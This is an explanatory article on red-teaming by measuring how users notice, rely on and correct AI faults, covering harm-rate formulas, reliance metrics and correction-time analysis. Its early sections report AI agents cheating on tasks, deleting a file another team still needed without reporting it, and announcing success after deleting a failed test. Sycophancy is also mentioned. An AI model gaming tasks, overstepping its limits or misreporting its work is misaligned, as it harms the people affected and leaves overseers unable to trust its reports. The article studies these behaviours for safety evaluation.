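# Observing how users respond to model behaviour as a red-teaming method

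## What it means to test the user's response and not only the model

Observing how users respond to model behaviour is a way of testing AI systems in which testers watch the users as well as the system. They look at whether a user notices a mistake, acts on it, and corrects it before it does damage. The method has roots in computer security, where organisations have long sent their own staff simulated phishing emails, and in research on human-computer interaction.

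Most of the systems in question run on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as answer in text. An agent's wrong action can do harm at once unless a person stops or undoes it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody believes it.

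Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before they cause harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to military war-gaming, where a red team played the enemy to expose the weak points of a plan. It later moved to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes four usual steps for AI systems that generate text or images. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results so that developers can reduce it. Participants draw out this behaviour mostly by writing prompts, by hand or with software.

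Red-teaming tests are usually model-only evaluations, which score what the AI system outputs or does and not how people react to it. A user-response study exposes people to model behaviour, either chosen by the testers or naturally occurring, and measures what those people believe, decide and do. A test can involve people and still be model-only. The startup Gray Swan, which opened a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, also runs contests in which members of the public try to break models' safeguards. Gray Swan counts 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. These rates measure how well the models resisted attacks written by people, but nobody measured how the models' answers affected the people who read them.

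### What a cheating rate leaves open

The tracker's best-known result concerns "reward hacking", which is cheating by an agent to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published it for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the high end, in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last figure and gives an example of the behaviour. An agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

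The benchmark records that the agent cheated, but not whether the person who set the task would have found out the same afternoon, or the other team a week later. The tracker has a risk area called "Human–AI interaction", but the benchmarks in that area also record how models and agents behave on set tasks.

The same gap appears with agents in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions of programming agents and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of them. One agent announced, with a green tick, that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted a test that it failed to convert. A programmer who reads only the summary will probably accept the work, while one who compares the test file with the old version can see that a test is missing. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so a score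 of its behaviour can't distinguish between them.

### Harm as a product of three rates

A simple product sets out the reasoning:

harm rate = fault rate × acceptance rate × uncorrected share

The fault rate is how often the fault appears. The acceptance rate is how often users go along with the fault when it appears, and the uncorrected share is the share of accepted faults that nobody corrects in time. A model-only evaluation estimates the fault rate, but measuring the other two requires people.

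Suppose users correct nothing, so the uncorrected share is 1. System A is faulty in 2% of tasks, and its users accept the faulty result 80% of the time, so it does harm in 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6% of tasks. System B is faulty in 4% of tasks, but its users accept the faulty result only 20% of the time, perhaps because its mistakes are easier to see. It does harm in 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8% of tasks. A looks twice as safe as B if only fault rates are compared, but it does twice the harm in use. Correction can reverse the order again. If A's users corrected three quarters of the faulty results they had accepted and B's users corrected none, A's harm rate would fall to 0.4%, half of B's.

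These figures are invented, and they don't mean that model-only rankings are generally worthless. The order changes only when users' responses to the models differ by a larger factor than the models' fault rates do. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Leaving correction aside, even if users let through all of Astra's cheats, they would have to let through fewer than 1.3% of Flash's for Astra to come out worse. That is hard to believe, so a buyer choosing between the two doesn't need a study of users. But according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Those rates differ by a factor of just under two, so a modest difference in how visible the cheating is would be enough to reverse the order.

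Averages across different kinds of fault can also mislead. Suppose a system makes obvious faults in 3% of tasks and subtle faults in 1%, and users accept a tenth of the obvious faults and nine tenths of the subtle ones. The obvious faults add 0.3 percentage points to the harm rate and the subtle ones add 0.9. A developer who removes every obvious fault cuts the fault rate from 4% to 1%, but the harm rate only falls from 1.2% to 0.9%. Multiplying the fault rate by the acceptance rate separately for each kind of fault, then adding up the results, is therefore safer.

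The fault rate and the acceptance rate are also not independent. Somebody who has checked a hundred results and found nothing wrong has some reason to check the next one less carefully, so a lower fault rate may raise the acceptance rate. The product of the two rates gives every harmful event the same weight, whether it is a misspelt name or a deleted database.

Some harms fit the scheme badly. If an agent can wipe a disk before anyone has had a chance to look, the risk depends almost entirely on the fault rate and hardly at all on acceptance. Someone who asks for instructions for a weapon wants the dangerous answer and won't reject it as a fault. Testing the model's safeguards is the natural approach to such requests, though some researchers want to measure people here too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a framework from March 2026, proposes asking whether a model meaningfully increases the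 harmful actions that users can perform, instead of whether it ever emits dangerous content. It lists red teaming, static benchmarks and outside annotation among the methods with blind spots on that question.

### The ancestor in security: simulated phishing

Security staff were measuring acceptance rates well before current AI. A phishing email is a fraudulent message that tries to make its reader click on a link or hand over a password. Testers can assess a mail filter by itself by counting the fraudulent messages that get past it. In a simulated phishing test, an organisation sends its employees harmless imitations during ordinary work and records who clicks and who reports the message. Each imitation is a planted fault, which testers insert on purpose to see how users react, so they know for certain that a careful reader ought to reject it.

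Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of a large Californian healthcare organisation through eight months of phishing tests in 2023. Each employee received one of ten different messages each month, and a click on the link counted as a failure. Only 1.82% of recipients clicked the link in a message about their Outlook password, while 30.80% clicked the link in one about vacation policy. An acceptance rate therefore applies to a particular fault shown to a particular group of people, not to users in general.

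In the first month, 9.7% of the employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, so the failures were not confined to a small careless minority, and passing one test was weak evidence of passing the next. The trial randomly assigned employees either to one of four kinds of training, shown on screen after a click, or to a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate averaged only 1.7 percentage points below the control group's. Changing the message affected behaviour far more than instructing the reader did. A phishing trial cannot establish that the same holds for AI systems, but if it does, changing how a fault looks to the user may achieve more than warning users to be careful.

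*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer view of the reporting side. It analyses records of 192,840 simulated emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of the emails and reported 5.62%. These figures overlap, because an employee can click on an email and then report it. In the terms of the product above, that person accepted the fault and then took a first step towards correcting it. For this reason, Hydari and colleagues define safe handling strictly, as a report without a click.

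Their figures also show why counting only failures can mislead. At least 81.9% of the emails drew neither a click nor a report, and in the campaigns that tracked opening, employees opened only about 35% of the messages. So most of the people who did not click had not caught anything, and many had probably never opened the email. The same problem arises in a study of AI users when a participant skips past a wrong answer without using it. The detection rate, the share of planted faults that users notice or block, should therefore be based on positive signs such as a report, a refusal or a correction.

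The parallel is limited because an employee can treat every doubtful email as hostile and lose little, while someone who works with an AI assistant wants its output, most of which may be right. A user who rejected everything would score perfectly on planted faults but get no benefit from the system. Both phishing studies cover only simulated messages and do not count the genuine ones that employees wrongly reported. A study of AI users has to include correct outputs and record how often people reject them.

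### The case for evaluating interactions

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for including the user in tests of AI systems. It focuses on harm that builds up through repeated use, such as emotional dependence, manipulation, or relying on a system for thinking one ought to do oneself. In a hypothetical example, a student talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety evaluation, but the conversations as a whole could push the student's decisions and attachments in a worrying direction.

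Critics make three complaints about existing tests. First, most are static, meaning they score single replies to single prompts, whereas people use these systems over many turns and sessions. Second, most are designed as if all users were alike. Researchers or paid crowdworkers typically write the prompts, but real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models adjust their answers to the person they appear to be talking to. Third, the tests may lack construct validity, meaning they may not measure what they are supposed to measure. Finding manipulative language in a reply, for example, does not establish that the reply changed anyone's decision.

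Some complaints about model-only evaluation are more serious than others. Testers can lengthen a conversation without recruiting anybody, and Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse already include multi-turn attacks. Testers can also vary the apparent user by writing prompts in different dialects or voices. The complaint about construct validity is harder to answer, because collecting more model replies doesn't show how often users accept them. In a medical trial by Bean and colleagues, for instance, models did much better alone than members of the public did with their help.

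Explainable AI, which tries to show users why a system gave a certain answer, provides a precedent. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recalls that researchers in the field built their methods on the assumption that more transparency would help people work better with AI. Studies with users then found that explanations can increase over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) and can make decisions worse. The assumption was reasonable, and only observing people could have corrected it.

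Ibrahim and colleagues would keep model-only tests. They suggest that once an experiment has tied a pattern in a model's replies to an effect on people, testers can search for that pattern automatically, as a cheap static test with a proven link to harm. This division of work seems sensible, because developers release models far faster than anyone can recruit participants, and Gray Swan alone lists 78 model reports. But the link may not last, since a new model can make the same kind of mistake more convincingly, and somebody would then have to repeat the experiment with people.

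### Two uses of the term "red teaming"

Whether this counts as red teaming depends on how the term is defined. In the narrow sense, it means attacking the model. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which Singh and colleagues quote, described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", with examples such as harmful outputs, undesirable system behaviour, limitations and the risk of misuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise treats red teaming and tests with ordinary users as separate levels of one programme. In the broad sense, red teamers test the system together with the people and organisation around it. This is closer to older military and security practice, which, according to Singh and colleagues, assumed that human, technical and contextual causes of failure are interwoven.

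Practitioners disagree about what red teaming should cover. In *Organization Matters* (2025), some see themselves as stand-ins for malicious hackers, while participants from technology companies describe work that also covers human factors. Critics of current practice mostly think it is too narrow. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts, and concluded that the interviewees' idea of risk leads them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that the field concentrates on how models behave and neglects how they work inside applications and social settings.

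From here on, "red teaming" has the broad sense. That sense could stretch to cover any research with users, so a study's purpose has to determine whether it counts. For example, a study that plants a wrong dose in a medical assistant's answer and counts how many people would take it is red teaming, but a survey that asks customers whether they like the assistant is market research.

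## Measuring whether users' trust is calibrated

Counting the people who would take a planted wrong dose measures reliance, which is what a person does with a system's output. Asking the same people how much they trust the medical assistant measures trust, which is an attitude. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Questionnaires cost much less than experiments, so testers would benefit if people's answers predicted their behaviour.

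### How closely reliance follows trust

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Another may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation as mistaken. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, notes that people at work who report low trust may follow an AI system anyway when they are short of time, overloaded or expected to use it.

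The measured link between trust and reliance varies a good deal. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found a much closer link in *Adjust for Trust*. Their participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. The researchers then checked whether participants who disagreed with the AI on the next problem switched to its answer. Across three experiments, the correlation between trust level and switching rate ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68%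 of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Part of the difference probably arises because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions made at each trust level before computing the correlation, which averages away most of the variation between people and between cases. Their ratings were also fresh, because participants gave them just before the next decision. Trust can therefore predict how a group will tend to act but be a poor guide to what one person will do with one answer. Estimating trust from the record of people's decisions is also hard. None of the methods Srinivasan and Thomason tried accurately identified the moments of high and low trust.

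*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may give a system a high score simply because it tends to agree with them, so testers have to observe reliance directly.

### Two groups with the same agreement rate

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people end up with the AI's answer:

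agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's answer ÷ all decisions

Two groups can have the same agreement rate even if one is better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In an invented example, each group makes 200 decisions between two options, with advice from an AI that is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40. Group one follows 144 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Group two follows 128 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones. Both groups follow the AI 160 times, so both have an agreement rate of 80%.

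With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one. Group one therefore makes 144 + 24 = 168 correct decisions, or 84%, while group two makes 128 + 8 = 136, or 68%. The AI alone would have scored 80%, so group two would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

Two separate rates bring out the difference:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers given

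under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers given

Group one has an over-reliance rate of 16/40 = 40% and an under-reliance rate of 16/160 = 10%. Group two's rates are 80% and 20%, respectively. The over-reliance rate is the acceptance rate in the earlier harm formula. If every wrong answer is a planted fault, and rejecting an answer counts as noticing the fault, the detection rate is 100% minus the over-reliance rate.

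Of the 22 experiments in the review, 16 report final accuracy, but it can't replace these rates because it depends on how often the AI is wrong. For example, an agent might show permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out. If 10 of its 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a user who approves everything makes the right decision 99% of the time but has an over-reliance rate of 100%.

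### Telling good judgement from general caution

A low over-reliance rate may mean that people recognise wrong answers, or only that they reject a lot of answers. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar in the 1950s, separates the two. Let H be the share of right answers that people follow and F the share of wrong answers that they follow. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

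bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25. Sensitivity is zero when people follow right and wrong answers equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. A negative bias means people lean towards accepting answers.

| Measure | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
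| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers followed (H) | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers followed (F) | 40% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 68% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 0 |
| Bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.84 |

Lee proposes a simpler version, the reliance slope, which is H − F. It is 0.5 for group one and 0 for group two.

The separation matters when a developer changes a product to make its users more careful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This gain does not show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). Explanations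 that make people follow more advice, whether right or wrong, will raise the overall score whenever most of the advice is right. A warning label could do the opposite, reducing over-reliance by making people reject more right and wrong advice alike.

If people follow every right answer or no wrong ones, z is infinite, and testers have to adjust the figures or collect more decisions before calculating sensitivity. Low sensitivity may not be the users' fault. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all of an AI's errors are random and undetectable, the best a user can do is to always follow it when it is more accurate than they are and never follow it when it is less accurate. A user who does this will have zero sensitivity, and training won't help.

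### What people thought before they saw the advice

People can show high sensitivity without judging the AI's answers at all. Someone who never looks at the advice, but answers 78% of the questions correctly whether the AI is right or wrong, will match 78% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. That gives a sensitivity of 1.54, about the same as group one's.

To find out whether a model's advice changes people's decisions, researchers ask for a decision before and after showing the advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, people judged whether a review was genuine or deceptive, saw a model's prediction and then judged again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of procedure.

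Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on it. They leave out every case in which the first decision already matched the advice, since nobody can tell whether such a person relied on the AI or on themselves. The remaining cases give:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions that met right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions that met wrong advice

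Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Group one's results show what they add. Suppose that the group began with 148 correct answers (120 of the 160 on which the AI was right and 28 of the 40 on which it was wrong) and that nobody abandoned a first answer that the AI confirmed. To reach its final figures, the group must have accepted right advice in 24 of the 40 cases where its first answer was wrong, a RAIR of 0.60, and rejected wrong advice in 24 of the 28 cases where its first answer was right, an RSR of 0.86. In 12 of the 16 cases where the group's final answer followed wrong advice, its first answer was already wrong. In only 4 did somebody give up a right answer because of the AI's advice.

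If the same group had instead begun with 140 correct answers (100 of the 160 where the AI was right and all 40 where it was wrong), RAIR would be 44/60 = 0.73 and RSR would be 24/40 = 0.60. The final decisions and the 40% over-reliance rate would be the same as in the first case, but people would have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 16 times, four times as often as before.

RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions, so researchers should report both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people readier to take good advice (higher RAIR) than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. The examples also made people worse at resisting bad advice (lower RSR) than they were with no explanation.

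Studies also use the same names for different calculations. Srinivasan and Thomason count over-reliance only among cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. By that definition, group one's over-reliance in the first case above is 4/28, or 14%, instead of 40%. Ten of the 22 reviewed experiments classify decisions without regard to the person's first answer, and ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. If the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision are all wrong, the decision counts as over-reliance in the first ten experiments but is not counted in the other ten. Anyone comparing rates from two studies has to check the denominators first.

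A model that flatters its users by confirming their mistakes may do considerable harm, but red teamers won't see any of it in RAIR or RSR, because both measures leave out cases of agreement. Asking users for a first decision is also artificial, since many people consult a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than usual.

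When the decision is a number, such as a price or a dose, researchers can measure how far a person moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A person who first guesses 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct, so a study of planted errors has to compute it separately for right and wrong advice. It is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. In the form given here, it also ignores the direction of the change, so a person who reacts against the advice and moves from 100 to 70 gets 0.5 as well.

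### Confidence in the system's answers

People can accept an answer while doubting it, and doubt may lead them to check it later. Some measures therefore use stated confidence instead of choices. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers:

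calibration gap = people's average confidence in the answers − the model's average confidence in them

If people are on average 85% confident in a model's answers and the model's own confidence is 70%, the gap is 15 percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence narrowed the gap. It also narrowed the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

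Comparing users' confidence with the model's assumes that the model's confidence is a good guide. If a model is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, users who are also 90% confident have no calibration gap but still trust it far too much. Testers who know the right answers can compare confidence with accuracy directly. They group the answers into bands by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, with more weight given to bands that contain more answers.

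An experiment on adversarial explanations, which are explanations written to make wrong answers persuasive, introduced a measure that needs only trust ratings and knowledge of which answers were right:

trust miscalibration gap = average trust in right answers − average trust in wrong answers

A large positive gap is good, despite the name. A gap near zero means that people trusted the wrong answers about as much as the right ones. The measure resembles sensitivity, but it concerns attitudes, so like every trust score, it doesn't show what people would have done.

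### Scoring whole records of use

No single measure covers all of this, and two recent frameworks combine several. Lee proposes starting from an interaction log that records, for each decision, the right answer, the person's first decision, the AI's answer, the final decision, the person's confidence if available, and the times of events. Lee then sorts the measures into four families.

- **Outcome.** These measures compare the final decisions with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone. One of them, avoidable error, is the share of cases in which the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right but the final decision was wrong. For group one it is 10% if the group began with 148 correct answers and 16% if it began with 140.
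- **Reliance.** This family includes over-reliance, under-reliance, the reliance slope and the time people take to confirm or override the AI.
- **Safety.** Here the log supplies right decisions that turned wrong after advice, dangerous errors that a person caught, reversals, and referrals to somebody else.
- **Learning.** These measures track whether reliance improves over repeated sessions and carries over to new tasks or new versions of the model.

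A company could compute much of the framework from ordinary records, without questionnaires. Lee presents it as a starting point and reports no new data, and at least one formula needs repair. Lee's "calibration gap" is the average distance between a person's confidence and the result, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A person who is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but has a gap of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An equally accurate person who always claims 100% confidence has a gap of only 0.20. The formula therefore gives the overconfident person a better score, which the expected calibration error would not do.

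Lee also describes switching from a right decision to a wrong one after AI advice as harm caused by the AI. But people sometimes change their minds without advice, so a study needs a comparison group that reconsiders its decisions without receiving any.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, tested their framework by applying 14 measures to data from four medical studies. They count 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the participants they list for the separate studies add up to 314. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis or assessment, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. Three of the studies used a simulated AI.

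| Study | Clinicians | Agreement with AI | Decisions changed | Odds of error without AI ÷ odds with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 6% | 1.06 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 24% | 2.00 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 1.61 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 8% | 1.21 |

The MRI and X-ray studies are a real counterpart to the invented groups. Their agreement rates are almost equal, but the orthopaedists reading X-rays changed four times as large a share of their decisions as the radiologists reading MRI scans, and advice halved the orthopaedists' odds of error. The radiologists hardly benefited. They were already right 79% of the time and the AI 80%, so always following it would have gained them almost nothing. They could have gained by taking its advice on the scans they had misread, but Campagner and colleagues found that they mostly kept their first answer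 on those scans.

Agreement can also hide errors. In the ECG study, the final decision and the AI's answer were both wrong in 27% of the cases where they matched.

The X-ray result is the most striking of the four but is based on the least data, only 84 decisions from seven people who each read 12 images. About 12,000 of the decisions came from the endoscopy study, so the pooled figures mostly reflect that study.

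Campagner and colleagues also combine appropriate behaviour into one score and correct it for chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − R) ÷ (1 − E)

Here R is the observed share of appropriate responses and E is the share expected if the person's and the AI's decisions were unrelated. A positive score means people did better than chance. The score was negative in three of the four studies, including the X-ray study, in which advice halved the odds of error. The definition of R is probably part of the reason. When the AI confirms a doctor's right answer, the response counts as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence rises, which can't happen if the doctor was already certain. The separate rates are easier to interpret than the combined score.

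### Trust that changes during use

All these measures average over many decisions, but a system can get worse halfway through a session. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that tries to follow trust as it changes. The program, called CRiDiT, keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1, one of the user's trust (H) and one of the system's trustworthiness (M), and compares them at every step:

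trust gap = H − M

CRiDiT reports over-trust if the gap exceeds a threshold and under-trust if it falls below the negative of that threshold. The threshold was between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the task.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, for a total of 144 steps. A hidden operator sometimes made the answers worse and lowered M accordingly. In one legal session, the operator introduced a fault and lowered M from 0.730 to 0.492, while H stayed at 0.876. By the next step, the participant had seen and rated the faulty answer, and H fell to 0.650. However, H did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the system got worse, even allowing for the one-step delay.

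The evidence is too weak to conclude that people overlook most faults. About 85% of the weight in H comes from whether the participant accepted the chatbot's answers and the rest from ratings, so H measures reliance more than trust. A participant may also have noticed a fault and thought it unimportant for the task.

The other estimate, M, is no firmer. It started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, while participants' trust started at 0.658 on average. CRiDiT therefore reported under-trust in every session before participants had typed anything. Ding and colleagues say the results describe the program, not its users. The results still show how much a running trust gap depends on the choice of starting point, and a red team using the method would first need an independent measure of M.

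Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift*, studied whether people can follow changes in a chatbot's behaviour. They recruited 246 people to chat with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From the activity inside the model, the researchers computed scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, which is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Participants rated the same traits before and after a ten-minute chat. The error was:

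calibration error = √[average over the six traits of (person's rating − model's internal score)²]

Ratings and scores ran from −1 to 1. In the first session, nobody saw the internal scores, and chatting made people's ratings less accurate. The error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a chatbot instructed to play roles. In the second session, some participants saw a chart of the scores. Their error was about a third of a standard deviation lower than that of the group without a chart, and a chart that changed with each message helped more than a fixed one. Over the whole study, people who never saw a chart became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour.

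The weak point is the standard against which users' trust is compared. One participant gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy after a conversation in which its internal empathy score averaged −0.38. The replies read as supportive. The participant was fooled if the internal score reflected a tendency that would have appeared later. Otherwise, the participant described the replies correctly and the score was a poor measure of them.

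Karny and colleagues checked that the scores tracked the traits they had instructed the model to show. This supports the scores in general but doesn't settle such a case. The people who saw the chart could also see the numbers that the researchers later marked their ratings against. Karny and colleagues reply that participants still had to combine the numbers over a whole conversation. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the chart helped anyone avoid a harmful reply.

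### Tasks without a known right answer

Nearly every formula above requires knowing which outputs were right. Weight of advice and the agreement rate don't, but neither can distinguish good reliance from bad. Testers who plant faults know that those outputs are wrong, but they still have to check the outputs they left alone. Otherwise they will count a participant who rejects an unplanned error as under-reliant.

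In records of ordinary use, the right answer may not be known until months later, if ever. Lee suggests checking a sample of cases, or watching for disagreements with the AI and referrals to a colleague. Disagreements and referrals show where people hesitated, but they don't reveal the errors that everybody accepted, which a red team most wants to find.

Some requests have no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, on which reasonable people may differ. If a chatbot advises someone to leave a partner, a tester can measure how much the person's opinion moved, but cannot label the change over-reliance without first deciding what the person ought to have done. Long factual answers are also difficult to assess. A six-paragraph reply may contain one false sentence, and a reader who uses only the other five paragraphs has neither followed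 nor rejected the reply as a whole. Testers can score such replies claim by claim if they record which claims the reader used.

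## Measuring how long users take to correct an error

Correction time is the time, or number of turns, between a fault appearing and the user correcting it. A user who notices a deleted file after ten seconds and one who notices it after the weekend count equally towards the detection rate, but the harm they suffer may differ greatly, because the uncorrected share in the harm formula depends on whether somebody corrects the fault in time.

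### From the fault to the repair

Correction time has three parts: how long the user takes to notice a fault after it appears, how long they then take to act, and how long the repair takes. Suppose an agent deletes a file at 10:00. The user opens the folder at 10:06 and asks where the file has gone, tells the agent at 10:07 to restore it from a backup, and has it back at 10:15. The user took six minutes to notice and one to act, and the repair took eight, so the correction time is 15 minutes. A clearer summary of the agent's actions might shorten the first part, but only a faster restore would shorten the last. A tester who records only the total can't tell which improvement the product needs.

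Each point leaves different marks in a log:

| Point | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault shown | The faulty answer appears | The agent takes the wrong action, or its result appears on screen |
| Fault noticed | The user asks about the faulty claim or looks it up | The user opens the changed file or rereads the task |
| Action taken | The user edits the text or asks for a correction | The user interrupts the agent, presses undo or takes over |
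| Damage repaired | The right answer replaces the wrong one wherever the user had copied it | The file or setting is back in a correct state |

An agent may make a mistake long before anything on the screen reveals it. Testers need to time the user's correction from the mistake, because that delay determines how much damage builds up, and also from the first visible sign, because that is a fairer measure of the user's alertness.

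The moment when a user notices an error is the hardest to time, because it happens in the user's head. A follow-up question only shows that the user had noticed by then. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers logged prompts, edits, test runs and returns to the task description, as well as keystrokes, cursor movements and gaze. Participants were not typing for 62.2% of the time in tasks where they fixed the defect, and 42.5% in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, so the moment of noticing can fall in a stretch with no typing in the log. Asking people at intervals whether they have seen anything wrong would time it more precisely, but would also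 make them more alert to errors.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty with AI agents. They examined 1,403 errors that agents made while working alone in browsers and desktop programs, and marked when each error began, when the agent recognised it and when the agent recovered. Of the 725 errors that the agents fixed, 172 had no visible moment of recognition.

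Their rules for marking errors would also suit a study of users. Failed attempts at repair count as part of the original error, but an error that returns after a successful repair counts as a new one. Recovery begins at the first step where there is evidence in the record that the error, or the obstacle it created, has gone, so an agent's announcement that it has fixed the problem doesn't count as recovery.

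### Seconds, turns or actions

Seconds are the right unit for correction time when harm grows with time, as when a shop's website displays a wrong price, but a poor one when most of that time is spent waiting for the model. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using a web agent. On a set of standard tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps and 93 seconds on average, or about 13 seconds a step. An agent twice as fast would shorten many correction times even if users were no more alert.

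For a chatbot, testers can count the turns a user takes to correct an error, so that breaks don't affect the measurement. For an agent that builds on its own mistakes, the number of further actions it takes before the user stops it is often more informative, since each action may add something to undo. But counts don't distinguish a user who studies a reply for five minutes from one who answers at once. If the log records the time of every event, testers can calculate elapsed time, turns and actions afterwards.

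### Users who never correct the error

An ordinary average of correction times is misleading because it leaves out the many users who never correct the error while testers are observing them. Suppose testers plant the same error in two designs of an assistant, and 100 people use each design for ten minutes. With design A, 40 people correct the error, after 2 minutes on average. With design B, 70 people correct it, after 3.5 minutes on average. A looks better by average correction time, but 60 of its users did not correct the error, compared with 30 of B's. B's average may be longer only because it includes people who would never have noticed the error in A.

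For the people who did not correct the error, testers know only that a correction would have taken more than ten minutes, if it ever came. Statisticians call such an observation censored. They handle it with a survival curve, a tool from medical research, where the event of interest is often death:

S(t) = share of users who have not corrected the error by time t

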